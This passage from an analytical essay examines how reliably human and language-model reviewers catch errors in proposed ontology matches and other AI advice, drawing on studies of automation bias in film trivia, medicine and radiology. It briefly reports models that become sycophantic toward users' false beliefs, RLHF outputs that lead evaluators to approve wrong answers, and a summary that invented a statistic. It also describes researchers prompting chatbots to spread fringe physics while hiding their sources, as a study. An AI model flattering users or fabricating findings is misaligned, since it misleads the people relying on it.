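The trade-off can be put in numbers. Suppose that reviewing a proposal takes 1 minute, that a correct match which survives the review saves 10 minutes of searching, and that a wrong match which gets through costs 50 minutes to repair. If p is the chance that a proposal is correct, FR the reviewer's false rejection rate and FA the false acceptance rate, then the expected saving in minutes is

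10 × p × (1 − FR) − 50 × (1 − p) × FA − 1

If a reviewer rejects 20% of correct matches and approves 30% of wrong ones, a proposal is worth reviewing only if it has at least a 70% chance of being correct. If the same reviewer approves just 5% of wrong ones, a one-in-three chance is enough. Qiang and colleagues suggest that aggressive models suit general subjects, where people can easily correct the results, but this depends on whether those people recognise near misses. If they don't, a cautious model is safer even when a single error does little harm.

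### Language models as arbiters

Sorting mismatches by hand is slow, so Qiang and colleagues had a language model sort the incorrect matches. Their prompt contained the matcher's label, the "intended label" from the reference, and the subject, for example "research conference". The model had to classify the matcher's label as irrelevant to the intended one, relevant to it, broader, or narrower, and briefly explain its choice.

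This prompt calls the reference's answer the "intended label", which assumes that the reference is right when that is the point in dispute. The options overlap, since a broader or narrower concept is also a relevant one. The arbiter was gpt-4o, one of the ten models tested, so it classified its own errors as well as the others'. Qiang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't guarantee an unbiased arbiter, and in 2024 they had suggested using a vote among several models or the judgment of human experts instead. The anatomy breakdown depends on this arbiter, which is a reason to give weight to the similar finding in *The Science Data Lake*.

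Researchers have measured language models as arbiters more carefully in systems that consult them only on uncertain matches. *Large Language Models as Oracles for Ontology Alignment* (Lushnei, Shumskyi and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2025) describes a system that uses LogMap to decide the easy cases and a language model to decide the rest. The best-performing prompt gave each concept's name, synonyms and broader category, and asked whether the two concepts meant the same thing, without revealing the reference's answer.

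In the anatomy task, LogMap was uncertain about 259 matches, of which 165 were correct and 94 wrong according to the reference. The arbiters differed greatly:

| Arbiter | False acceptance rate | False rejection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 68% | 1% |
| Llama 3 70B | 64% | 1% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 49% | 9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 26% | 5% |
| Qwen3 8B | 18% | 24% |

Across nine biomedical tasks, Gemini 2.5 Flash approved 27% of the wrong matches on average and rejected 18% of the correct ones. Newer models would probably do better, given the improvement between the two Gemini versions. A team should still test its own arbiter on cases with known answers. Asking the same arbiter again helps little, since results barely changed over four runs.

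The arbiter helped overall, raising LogMap's average precision from 81% to 85% while recall fell by about one point. In OAEI's 2025 biomedical track, LogMap ranked second of ten systems with an arbiter and fifth without one. Lushnei and colleagues estimate that the arbiter was about as useful as a simulated expert who gives wrong answers at random 20% of the time. A real arbiter's errors are unlikely to be random, and if they cluster on near misses, the next reviewer will find them harder to notice.

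Whether a 20% error rate is acceptable depends on how many wrong candidates the arbiter sees. Abd Nikooie Pour and colleagues tested two systems, ALIN and LogMap, with simulated reviewers on the conference vocabularies. Without review, ALIN had an F1 score of 0.67. A perfect reviewer raised it to 0.79, but a reviewer who erred 20% of the time lowered it from 0.67 to 0.64. ALIN had submitted more than 500 candidates, most of them wrong, so only 36% of this reviewer's approvals were right. LogMap submitted 246, and its score hardly changed.

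In the sarcoma example, MILA's arbiter rejected the kidney disease and accepted the right answer. However, MILA doesn't use the model when two concepts are each other's closest candidates. If the true counterpart is missing from the other vocabulary, MILA could accept a similar but incorrect concept without any check.

The main risk is that the arbiter makes the same error as the matcher. *Consistency Is Not Coherence* (Rovai, 2026) examines this with vocabularies used in British defence and infrastructure. In one of them, IES, an Event lasts for a time and has participants. Its correct counterpart in another, HQDM, is "activity", because HQDM uses "event" for the instant at which something begins or ends. Rovai gave two versions of a Qwen model 12 concepts, each with a list of candidates and the option to answer that none fitted. One version got 6 right and the other, which had extra training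 on IES, got 7. Both wrongly matched IES's Event with HQDM's event, as did two versions of LogMap, which uses no language model.

Both models found the easy counterparts, such as "state" and "period of time", and failed where the vocabularies used similar words for different ideas. Rovai points out that 12 questions and two models from one family can't support any claim about error rates. OAEI (2026) released data for the defence track that include a similar test on two pairs of vocabularies, which will allow a larger trial.

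Rovai's alternative is a logical reasoner, a program that works out what follows from the definitions in both vocabularies once the matches are added. LogMap's matches implied that every activity in HQDM is an instantaneous event, which HQDM does not state. A reasoner doesn't depend on how similar the words are, so it can catch errors that a matcher and an arbiter share. But it finds only conflicts with what the vocabularies state, and IES has no rules that make two classes mutually exclusive, so a wrong match can still pass.

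### Which mismatches go to which reviewer

A workable rule is to let a non-expert decide a mismatch only if something written in the vocabularies settles it, such as a definition, a synonym or a listed subclass. Everything else goes to an expert. Applied to the six types, the rule gives:

| Mismatch | First step | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| False | Read both definitions | Non-expert |
| Too broad or too narrow | Look up the subclass lists | Non-expert if the lists settle it, otherwise an expert |
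| Related | Put the rival answers side by side, with definitions and neighbouring concepts | Expert |
| Missing from the reference | Check a sample for this system and pair of vocabularies | Expert |
| Missing from the model | Check whether the search step offered the match to the model | Non-expert, or an expert if the reference's match looks doubtful |

A language model can do the first sorting, but it will put some cases in the wrong row. A non-expert who receives a "false" match and finds that the definitions overlap should pass it to an expert. For matches missing from the reference, an expert checks a sample. If nearly all the sampled matches are wrong, the team can reject the rest and lose few correct ones. If many are right, the reference is incomplete, and an expert needs to see the rest too.

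An expert should also check a small random sample of the matches on which the system and the reference agree, in case they share an error like the one with Event. Shared errors are more likely when matching systems helped to produce the reference, as they did in the defence track.

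## What non-expert reviewers accept

The sorting rule is based on the assumption that non-experts would approve too many wrong matches if nothing in the vocabularies showed whether a match was correct. The relevant experiments used film trivia, medical advice and physics rather than vocabularies, so their results apply only partly.

The experiments also measured different things. A reader may believe an answer, prefer it to another, or act on it, and can do one without the others. For example, a reviewer can prefer ConferenceChair to SessionChair as a match for Chair while believing that both are wrong. If the only choices are "yes" and "no", the same reviewer may approve a match they only half believe. An error gets through only when somebody approves it, but several of the experiments measured ratings or trust instead of approval.

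### Preferring a fluent answer

In a study by communication scientists at Radboud University in the Netherlands, users rated an eloquent chatbot that gave incorrect information just as highly as a curt one that gave correct answers, according to the university's *ChatGPT and other AI chatbots*.

The two chatbots differed in both style and accuracy, so their equal ratings don't show that readers missed the errors. If fluency added a point to a rating and false statements took a point away, the two would come out level even if every reader had noticed the falsehoods. But the result does mean that a team can't filter out wrong answers by asking reviewers for a general rating of quality, because good writing can offset errors. The team needs to ask separately whether each statement is true.

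Hedrih (2025), in *Startling study finds people overtrust AI-generated medical advice*, describes three experiments by Shruthi Shekar and colleagues. They took 150 patient questions and doctors' replies to them from the online forum HealthTap, and had GPT-3, a language model from 2020, answer the questions too. Four physicians judged how accurate the model's answers were. The researchers then selected 30 accurate AI answers, 30 inaccurate ones and 30 of the doctors' replies.

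Each experiment had 100 online participants. In one, participants could not tell the model's answers from the doctors'. In another, they rated how valid, trustworthy and complete each answer was and whether they would follow its advice. A third group gave the same ratings to answers randomly labeled as coming from a doctor, an AI or a doctor assisted by an AI.

Participants rated the inaccurate AI answers about as highly as the doctors' replies. They also reported a strong tendency to follow the potentially harmful advice in those answers and to seek medical attention they didn't need.

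Participants still rated the accurate AI answers as significantly more valid, trustworthy and complete than the inaccurate ones and the doctors' replies, so their ratings contained some information about accuracy. But a reviewer who approved every answer that seemed as good as a doctor's forum reply would have approved most of the inaccurate answers. The doctors' replies may have been a low standard for comparison, since doctors usually volunteer on the forum and probably don't try to give the most thorough answer they could.

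The participants were reading other people's questions, so their stated intention to follow the advice is weak evidence of what a patient would do.

### Acting on wrong advice

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) report five experiments in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*. They asked 3,132 people the same six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Participants could always leave a question blank or write that they didn't know. Some could also get advice from a language model, Step 3.5 Flash, which answered these questions wrongly almost every time. The researchers had picked details that people seldom write about online, and a model is likely to guess at such facts.

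In the first experiment, with 314 people, participants without the model declined 36% of the questions, and those with it declined 6%. The live model had failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so the researchers repeated the experiment with 310 new people, using recorded answers from the model. Participants without the model then declined 44% of the questions, and those with it declined 3%.

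The other three experiments added a financial incentive for half the participants, who gained 10 cents for each correct answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. In the table, each arrow runs from the figure for people without AI advice to the figure for people with it, and "wrong" is 100% minus the other two columns.

| Experiment | Paid for accuracy? | Declined | Correct | Wrong |
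|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice on request, 812 people | No | 17% → 1% | 28% → 10% | 55% → 89% |
| | Yes | 21% → 2% | 33% → 17% | 46% → 81% |
| Advice on request, payment reminders, 843 people | No | 32% → 2% | 28% → 11% | 40% → 87% |
| | Yes | 41% → 8% | 27% → 16% | 32% → 76% |
| Advice always shown, payment reminders, 853 people | No | 35% → 1% | 27% → 7% | 38% → 92% |
| | Yes | 39% → 7% | 27% → 14% | 34% → 79% |

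Among the unpaid participants in the 843-person experiment, the model's advice raised the share of wrong answers by 47 percentage points. The share of "don't know" answers fell by 30 points, and the share of correct answers fell by 17. So some participants replaced a correct answer that they knew, or could have worked out, with the model's wrong one. Psychologists use the term automation bias for the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion despite evidence against it.

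Most participants seem to have believed the answers they gave. Marcoccia and colleagues asked about confidence only in the 812-person experiment. Unpaid participants in that experiment rated their confidence at 30 out of 100 without advice and 76 with it, although those with advice got only 10% of the questions right.

Paying participants based on their answers helped a little. Under these payment rules, answering is worthwhile only if the chance of being right is above 50%, the same threshold as for a model that loses one point per error. In the 843-person experiment, paid participants asked for advice on an average of 4.5 of the six questions, while unpaid participants asked on 5.3. Paid participants also declined to answer more often and got more answers right, but they still did far worse than people who had no access to the model. Based on the figures in the table, paid participants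 with access to the model lost about 36 cents each over the six questions, and those without access lost about 3 cents.

The researchers had predicted that payment would increase "I don't know" answers less when AI advice was available. They found no sign of this in any of the three experiments, so the small effect of payment seems to have been independent of the large effect of the advice.

It also made little difference whether people asked for the advice or received it automatically. The automatic version is closest to a reviewer's situation, since the reviewer sees a proposed match before thinking about the question.

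Marcoccia and colleagues argue that the result can't be sensible delegation, because the advice was so bad. That seems too strong, since participants couldn't have known that the researchers had chosen questions the model would get wrong. Three newer models, including GPT-5.5, all failed on the hardest question but were frequently right on the other five, so it is often reasonable to trust an AI about films. The experiments show that people can't tell when trusting it is a mistake, and that they rarely hold back despite this.

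### Missing a correction

Readers sometimes miss an error even when the model's answer points it out. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) examined how seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, responded in five languages to requests containing a false statement. The user was presented as either a student who wanted study resources related to the statement or a professor who wanted papers related to it. The models objected to the statement in 65% of their answers, often indirectly, for instance by calling it an oversimplification. In 29% of all answers, they mixed an objection with praise or agreement.

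The researchers then tested 300 online workers, 100 each for English, German and Chinese. Each worker rated the accuracy of a false statement on a five-point scale, read a model's answer to a student who had repeated it, listed the three best search terms in the answer, and rated the statement again. They did this for five statements. Depending on the group, all five answers:

- refuted the statement outright,
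- objected to it only indirectly,
- agreed or praised it first and then objected indirectly, or
- only agreed with it or praised it.

In English and German, only outright refutation reliably reduced belief in the false statements. Even after a refutation, English speakers rated the statement as somewhat or very inaccurate only 47% of the time, and German speakers 44%. After an indirect objection, the figure was 29% for both. The objections were also easy to overlook because they took up only two or three lines, while the models' answers to such requests averaged 47 lines.

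Chinese speakers changed their minds significantly only when the answer agreed first and then objected indirectly. This may reflect a cultural difference in how people take criticism, but it could also be chance, since each group had only about 25 people. The Chinese speakers also had more formal education and read a partly different set of statements, which could also explain the difference.

The workers thought they were judging search terms, and a reviewer who is looking for errors would probably do better. The researchers also chose difficult statements, which at least one model had failed to reject when asked directly whether they were true. Because every statement was false, it is unclear whether outright refutation made readers more discerning or just more sceptical. To find out, a study would need to include true statements and measure how often readers reject those too.

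A matching system that adds a comment to each match could cause the same problem. Suppose the comment reads, "These concepts are closely related, although ConferenceChair may be somewhat more specific." The possible difference in specificity is a reason to reject the match, but a reviewer who is skimming will probably take the comment as support.

### Errors that only a specialist can see

For *Large language models eroding science understanding* (2026), Collins, Grote and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-5.1 to build two chatbots that give wrong answers about physics. One covered gravitational waves and the other covered the fine-structure constant, a number of about 1/137 that sets the strength of the electromagnetic force. The researchers gave each chatbot ten papers from viXra, an online archive of alternative views, and told it to treat them as authoritative, not to compare them with mainstream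 work and not to cite anything that would lead back to viXra. Choosing the papers took about ten hours per subject, and the model did not need retraining.

Two physicists marked the answers to eleven questions, scoring each answer out of 10. Ordinary ChatGPT got between 6 and 10 on each question, and the altered chatbots got 2 or less. The physicists had picked the papers and written the questions, so they probably knew which chatbot gave each answer, but the gap in scores is too wide for that knowledge to explain much of it.

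Right and wrong answers could begin the same way. When asked whether LIGO, an observatory in the United States, had detected gravitational waves, both versions answered yes. The altered one then said that the signals were not ripples in spacetime but waves in "field-intensity" or the vacuum. A non-expert who knew only that LIGO had made a famous discovery would have no objection to the first half of that answer and couldn't judge the second.

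Collins and colleagues didn't test any lay readers. They infer that such readers would be convinced, partly because the three authors who aren't physicists could not have spotted the difference without help. That is plausible, but a careful non-expert could have noticed a contradiction. The altered chatbot's first answer about the fine-structure constant lists ten derivations, from sphere packing to knots in spacetime. One of them puts the inverse of the constant at about 136.85, whereas a formula in the next answer gives about 137.036. Readers need no physics to see that these can't both be right, but they would have to read closely and not let the amount of detail reassure them.

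In *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper*, Illingworth (2026) describes asking Claude to summarise a study of poetry workshops. The summary reported that poetry improves memory by 27%. The study did not measure memory, and the figure appeared nowhere in it. Illingworth caught the error only because he had co-written the paper. This is one anecdote, but it illustrates how a precise number can make a claim look like a measured result.

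### Which cues the experiments isolate

Readers who can't judge the content of an answer have to rely on other signs of quality. To isolate the effect of one sign, researchers have to change it while keeping everything else the same, and only some of the experiments did so.

Researchers have isolated tone as one factor in what people accept. McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, reports that Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar found people more likely to trust misinformation from a more conversational chatbot. The more conversational the chatbot was, the more people set aside their usual doubts about machines, even when the information was "ridiculously wrong".

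| Cue | What the researchers varied | Isolated? |
|---|---|---|
| An answer is available | Whether people answering film questions had AI advice | Yes |
| Conversational tone | How conversational the chatbot was | Yes |
| Stated author | Whether a medical answer carried the name of a doctor, an AI or both | Yes |
| Fluency | Whether a chatbot was fluent but wrong or curt but correct | Not in the reported comparison, because accuracy changed along with style |
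| Directness of a correction | Refutation, indirect objection or agreement | Partly, because the answers were real ones that also differed in other ways |
| Length and detail | Nothing | No |

In the medical experiments, people trusted accurate AI answers more if they thought a doctor had given them. Length and detail probably matter too. Participants tended to find GPT-3's answers more thorough than the doctors', and the fringe-physics answers were very long. But none of these researchers compared a long and a short version of the same wrong answer.

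When non-experts review proposed matches, the most important cue is that the system gave an answer at all. The model in the film experiments was told to answer briefly, so long explanations can't account for the results, and a proposed match is even shorter than those answers. Removing persuasive wording from a system's output therefore probably won't make non-experts much more critical.

Tone is also a poor guide to accuracy. According to the Oxford Internet Institute's *OII researcher Franziska Sofia Hafner explains why friendly chatbots make more mistakes*, training chatbots to sound warmer made them up to 30% less accurate and 40% more likely to validate users' false beliefs. Training on human ratings (RLHF) can have a similar drawback. Wen and colleagues found that evaluators approved more wrong answers from models trained this way.

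### How far the results apply to review work

Nearly all the advice in the film experiments was wrong, whereas a matching system's proposals are a mixture of right and wrong, so deferring to the model affects accuracy differently. People without advice got about 28% of the film questions right, so they would have done better by always following the model if it had been right more often than that. Following a good model makes sense if all you want is an answer.

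A reviewer's job is to find the model's errors, and a reviewer who approves every proposal has a false acceptance rate of 100%, however good the model is. Marcoccia and colleagues note that no one has yet tested whether people are just as likely to stop answering "I don't know" when the advice is usually correct. They might be even more likely to, because they would learn from experience to trust it.

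Most reviewers can look things up, but the workers in *Pushback in a Haystack* were told not to, and Marcoccia and colleagues didn't record whether their participants did. Access to sources doesn't necessarily solve the problem, however. In *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*, Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha (2026) watched 16 academic researchers use chatbots for half an hour on tasks from their own work. These participants had more training in checking sources than most lay reviewers, though many had worked on their topic for a year or less.

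The researchers in the study had trouble checking answers because the chatbots often didn't make clear which sources they had used, and the answers weren't always faithful to those sources. None of the researchers who used Google's Gemini tried its double-check function. A study of 16 people is too small to estimate an error rate, but it suggests that the artificial setting of the other experiments isn't the only reason people fail to check. Checking a match between two vocabularies is easier in one respect, because the reviewer knows the evidence should be in the vocabularies' files.

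The age of the models matters most for the medical experiments. Current models almost certainly give far fewer inaccurate medical answers than GPT-3 did, but lay readers may not catch a larger share of the remaining errors. Better models may make fewer obvious mistakes, so the errors that remain would be harder to see. This is a guess, because none of these experiments compared how readily people accept errors from older and newer models.

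### What helped non-experts

Non-experts did best when given a reason for doubt that they could understand. 47% of English speakers recognised a false statement when it was refuted outright, compared with 29% when the objection was indirect. Liao and Sundar found that verification tools can make people more sceptical of a chatbot's information, and according to McVerry, they think such tools may restore the doubt that a conversational style removes. More doubt is useful only if it falls mainly on wrong answers, so a team that adds such a tool should also measure its reviewers' false rejection rate.

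Among people with AI advice, paying for accuracy raised the share of correct answers by 5 to 7 percentage points, but they still scored well below people who had no advice.

Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that people familiar with how AI models work are less susceptible to persuasion by chatbots. One researcher suggests that knowing a bot makes mistakes could protect them. But people who know about AI may also differ from others in other ways, so this doesn't show that teaching reviewers about AI would have the same effect.

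Seeing no suggestion can be better than seeing a wrong one. In *Know What Not To Know* (2023), 108 people in Britain labelled sentences about jackets and laptops with the help of a classifier, a program that proposes a label. Most of them could presumably judge these everyday subjects for themselves, but those who saw wrong suggestions still chose the correct label significantly less often than those for whom the classifier made no suggestion.

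This weakens the case for matching systems that propose uncertain matches freely. Such systems save time if reviewers reject the wrong proposals, because rejecting a match is quicker than searching for a missing one. But a wrong proposal can also change the answer a non-expert would have given. A team whose reviewers are mostly non-experts should prefer a cautious model, or send reviewers only the proposals they can confirm or rule out using the vocabulary files.

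## What expert reviewers catch and miss

An expert who knows enough to reject a wrong answer may not do so when a machine proposes it. Qazi and colleagues tested this in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI, which covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically.

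Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could use their usual reference sources and, if they chose, ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half the physicians got unaltered recommendations, and the other half got recommendations with deliberate errors in three cases. Three other physicians, who didn't know which group an answer came from, scored the diagnostic reasoning: the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

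| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Leading diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

The adjusted differences come from a statistical model, so they don't equal the gap between the two columns.

The averages understate the effect of the errors, because half of the second group's cases had none. If those physicians did as well as the first group on the error-free cases, they got the leading diagnosis right in only about 62% of the flawed ones. According to NEJM Clinician, a publication for practising doctors, about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT. If the errors affected only those who consulted it, their accuracy on the flawed cases fell by roughly 41 percentage points.

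The course on AI was not enough to protect the physicians. It may have helped, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison. It also had no group without AI advice, so the result shows that wrong advice is worse than right advice, but not that it is worse than none. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a later trial with 72 physicians, tested an additional safeguard.

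In a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals, incorrect AI recommendations pushed diagnostic accuracy significantly below what the professionals achieved unaided, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI in medical education. The review also reports that correct recommendations made an accurate decision ten times as likely, which presumably refers to the odds.

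### How far experience protects

The clearest comparison between levels of experience comes from a breast imaging study that did not involve a language model. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. The radiologists saw a suggested rating for each mammogram, supposedly from an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which probably encouraged the radiologists to trust the system, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

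| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong | Correct over all 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

The last column follows from the other two. The suggestions were right 70% of the time, so only the most experienced group did better than someone who copied every suggestion, and the margin was small.

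Inexperienced, moderately experienced and very experienced readers performed almost equally well when the suggestion was right. A team that judged its reviewers only on such cases would not learn that the very experienced readers were more than twice as good as the inexperienced ones at resisting a wrong suggestion. When the suggestion was wrong, moderately experienced readers were right only five percentage points more often than inexperienced ones. Even the very experienced readers got more than half of the wrongly labelled mammograms wrong, although some of them may have chosen an incorrect rating other than the suggested one.

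Inexperienced readers were especially prone to follow suggestions that made an image look more suspicious than it was. On the researchers' measure of this bias, inexperienced readers scored 4.0, moderately experienced readers 2.4, and very experienced readers 1.2.

Studies with language models have mostly tested one level of experience at a time. *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 111 novice medical students. Misleading AI explanations significantly reduced their accuracy, while correct explanations did not significantly improve it. Liu, Han and colleagues report that junior trainees and non-specialists agree with incorrect AI outputs more often than others do.

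Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) studied 101 American radiologists, with an average of 13.6 years of medical experience, in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 real cases from a short description and at least one scan. Some worked alone, and the rest saw GPT-4's answer in one of three forms. The researchers did not correct GPT-4's mistakes.

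| Form of the advice | GPT-4 correct | Radiologists who gave GPT-4's diagnosis when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, with little or no explanation | 75% | 25.0% to 30.6% |
| Ranked list of five diagnoses | 65% (first on the list) | 63.3% to 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 30.4% |

When the table gives a range, the lower figure is for cases where GPT-4's diagnosis was wrong but its explanation was correct, and the higher figure is for cases where both were wrong.

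These radiologists resisted a single wrong diagnosis fairly well, but a ranked list more than doubled the rate at which they made the same error as GPT-4. This is surprising, because doctors use such lists to avoid settling on an answer too early. The difference may partly reflect which cases GPT-4 got wrong, since it erred on only four to seven of the 20 in each format, and not always the same ones. Some radiologists would also have reached the same wrong diagnosis without any advice.

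### Judging fabricated research

A physician can check advice on a clinical case against the symptoms and test results, but a research abstract offers much less to check because the data are in the full paper. *ER Doctors Would Act on Fake AI Abstracts* (Yesil, 2026) describes a study from the *Journal of Medical Internet Research* of 20 physicians in emergency medicine and trauma surgery at four German hospitals. Each physician judged four abstracts that GPT-5 had written in Thinking mode. Half of the abstracts made accurate claims, and the other half made deliberately false ones with plausible explanations.

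The physicians made 80 judgments, 40 of accurate abstracts and 40 of false ones. They said they would act on the abstract in 31 of the accurate cases and 23 of the false ones. Treated as reviewers, they had a false acceptance rate of 57.5% and a false rejection rate of 22.5%.

The physicians' average accuracy ratings were 3.15 for the true abstracts and 2.88 for the false ones, a difference that could be due to chance. The ratings for structure and grammar were almost identical. Yesil concludes that persuasiveness drove the physicians' decisions, because the abstracts they would act on had higher ratings for accuracy, precision and structure. But anyone who acts only on claims they believe would produce the same pattern, so these ratings don't show what made the false claims believable.

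Yesil also writes that the doctors accepted false abstracts almost as often as true ones, which is a little harsh given the gap of 20 percentage points. The study is too small to show how well the doctors could tell the difference. Their odds of acting on a true abstract were 2.55 times their odds of acting on a false one, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.96 (no ability to tell them apart) to 6.73 (a considerable ability).

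An expert who sees only the two labels of a proposed match has similarly little to check.

### What experts notice

Experts can also see errors that other careful readers don't. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026) studied a system that answers questions about scientific papers. Three scientists on the research team, with 15 to 40 years of experience, judged its answers about papers they had written. The team derived a schema of 20 error patterns in seven categories from 68 questions and answers. Ten other scientists then used the schema on answers about their own papers.

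One question was about how engineers had tested a microphone array before putting it into service. The model's answer included a place, a year and the claim that 8 of the 185 microphones had needed replacing. A model developer who reviewed the answer noted that it lacked detail and crucial information. The expert noted that it left out the array's main initial test, which had produced most of the lessons for improving the array. The expert also saw that the answer misrepresented the order of events, which the developer had not noted.

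Martin-Boyle and colleagues describe other errors that take specialist knowledge to recognise, such as misrepresenting cause and effect in an experiment, or merging two theories that are only superficially similar. Merging theories in this way resembles the near misses in ontology matching, such as matching "event" across the two defence vocabularies even though each uses the word in a different sense.

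The ten scientists readily noticed incorrect or incomplete answers, but even though the answers were about their own work, they tended to overlook subtle fabrications and citation errors until the schema drew attention to them. This is probably because experts read for the substance and don't look up the citations, a habit that may also help explain how invented references get into published papers.

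The schema appeared to help, but part of the improvement may have come from looking at the answers again. The scientists also differed in which types of error they considered important, so one expert's approval is better evidence against some kinds of error than against others. Checking that a cited paper exists takes no specialist knowledge, and a non-expert with a library catalogue may do it more reliably than an expert focused on the argument.

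### Why experts miss errors

Some experts lack the knowledge a case requires, and others have it but don't apply it. Both problems are common in medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, notes that gaps in knowledge and biases in thinking contribute comparably to diagnostic failures. Warning reviewers to be careful could help with a bias but can't supply missing knowledge, so a team needs to know which problem it has.

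Automation bias can start before the expert has weighed any evidence. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports on a study that tracked radiologists' eye movements. When the AI wrongly indicated that there was no cancer, the median share of cancers that the radiologists found fell from 71% to 39%. They also looked at the cancers less often and for less time. At least some of them, then, relied on the AI to decide where to look, rather than examining the cancer and then deferring to the AI.

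Experts may miss matches that a system fails to propose, even ones they could easily have found. If the system reports no match for Chair, for example, an expert may never search for Chairman.

Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees, whatever its source. An expert who first sees ConferenceChair proposed as a match for Chair will probably ask whether it is acceptable. If the same expert had only the list of classes in Cmt, they would have to ask which one fits best, and might choose Chairman. Both answers can seem reasonable, so the order in which the expert sees them affects the result.

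Unlike automation bias, anchoring doesn't depend on special trust in machines. In an experiment described in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, physicians decided how many doses of an effective drug to give to patients. An AI system had wrongly classified some of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug. Most physicians gave those patients more doses and judged the drug more effective for them, regardless of their attitude to AI or their opinion of the system's reliability.

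If trust in the machine had been the main cause, sceptical physicians should have resisted more, so the result fits anchoring somewhat better than automation bias. The extra doses may also have misleadingly confirmed the error, since a drug will seem to work better in a group that gets more of it. Dratsch and colleagues' experiment can't separate anchoring from automation bias. That would take another group of radiologists who saw the same wrong ratings but believed a colleague had made them.

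Lack of time makes both problems worse. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) associates automation bias particularly with time pressure and heavy workloads. It adds that organisations often introduce AI to lighten the workload, and that clinicians may review its output less carefully to get that benefit. Liu, Han and colleagues report that people defer to a system more as its output becomes harder to verify. An expert who must review 200 matches in an hour has 18 seconds for each, enough to read two labels but not to find out how each vocabulary uses its label. More time doesn't fully solve the problem. The physicians in Qazi and colleagues' trial had an average of twelve and a half minutes per case, and the errors still misled many of them.

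Expert reviewers lack the knowledge they need to check answers outside their specialty. *Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026) reports on a randomised study in which internal medicine faculty received specialist consultation advice. They rated AI-generated advice as highly as advice from human specialists, and they adopted its recommendations at nearly the same rate whether they thought it came from AI or a human specialist.

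Physicians usually ask for a consultation because a question goes beyond their own field, so they can't easily judge the reply. The equal rates suggest that these physicians weren't giving machines special credit and would have relied on any apparently competent adviser. They reviewed those answers as non-experts. In the same way, a heart surgeon may recognise a wrong match between two parts of the heart but approve a wrong match between two sarcomas.

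Expertise may also fade with disuse. Sánchez cites a study of colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. After AI assistance became routine, the share of unassisted examinations that found an adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study compared two periods, so a change in patients or staff could also explain the fall.

### What experts gain from correct advice

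Experts can still do better with AI than without it. In the study by Spitzer and colleagues, radiologists who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who worked alone (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2), even though a fifth of the advice was wrong. The other two forms of advice brought smaller gains that could have been due to chance.

Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a written chain of reasoning lets doctors find and correct the model's mistakes. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for the overall gain. Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with the reasoning (30.4%) as with a bare answer (25.0% to 30.6%), and the step-by-step answers were right more often to begin with. When the researchers compared only cases where all three forms were equally right or wrong, the reasoning no longer had a significant effect,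 although this restriction removed the cases where advice could make the most difference. Liu, Han and colleagues report that explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations.

The strongest evidence of benefit comes from cancer screening. Sánchez describes a Swedish trial with 105,934 participants that compared AI-supported mammogram reading with the standard method, in which two radiologists read each image. AI support raised the number of cancers found from 5.0 to 6.4 per thousand women and cut the reading workload by 44%. Readers correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women with either method. That share would probably have fallen if the radiologists had accepted every false alarm from the AI, so experts can filter a system's errors while benefiting from its correct suggestions.

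Experts also fail to use good advice. In another trial that Sánchez reviews, physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and those without it scored 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians with access must have rejected many of the model's correct answers or never asked for them. Warning experts about wrong outputs could lead them to use even fewer of the correct ones.

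Sánchez rates the evidence of benefit in screening as stronger than the evidence of harm, much of which comes from single studies, simulated readings or trials that lack the necessary comparison. This is a fair judgement on whether hospitals should use AI. It is less reassuring about human review, because a screening programme can find more cancers overall even if its radiologists usually accept the AI's mistakes. The experiments with wrong advice are smaller, but they measure whether reviewers catch those mistakes.

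### Planted and natural errors

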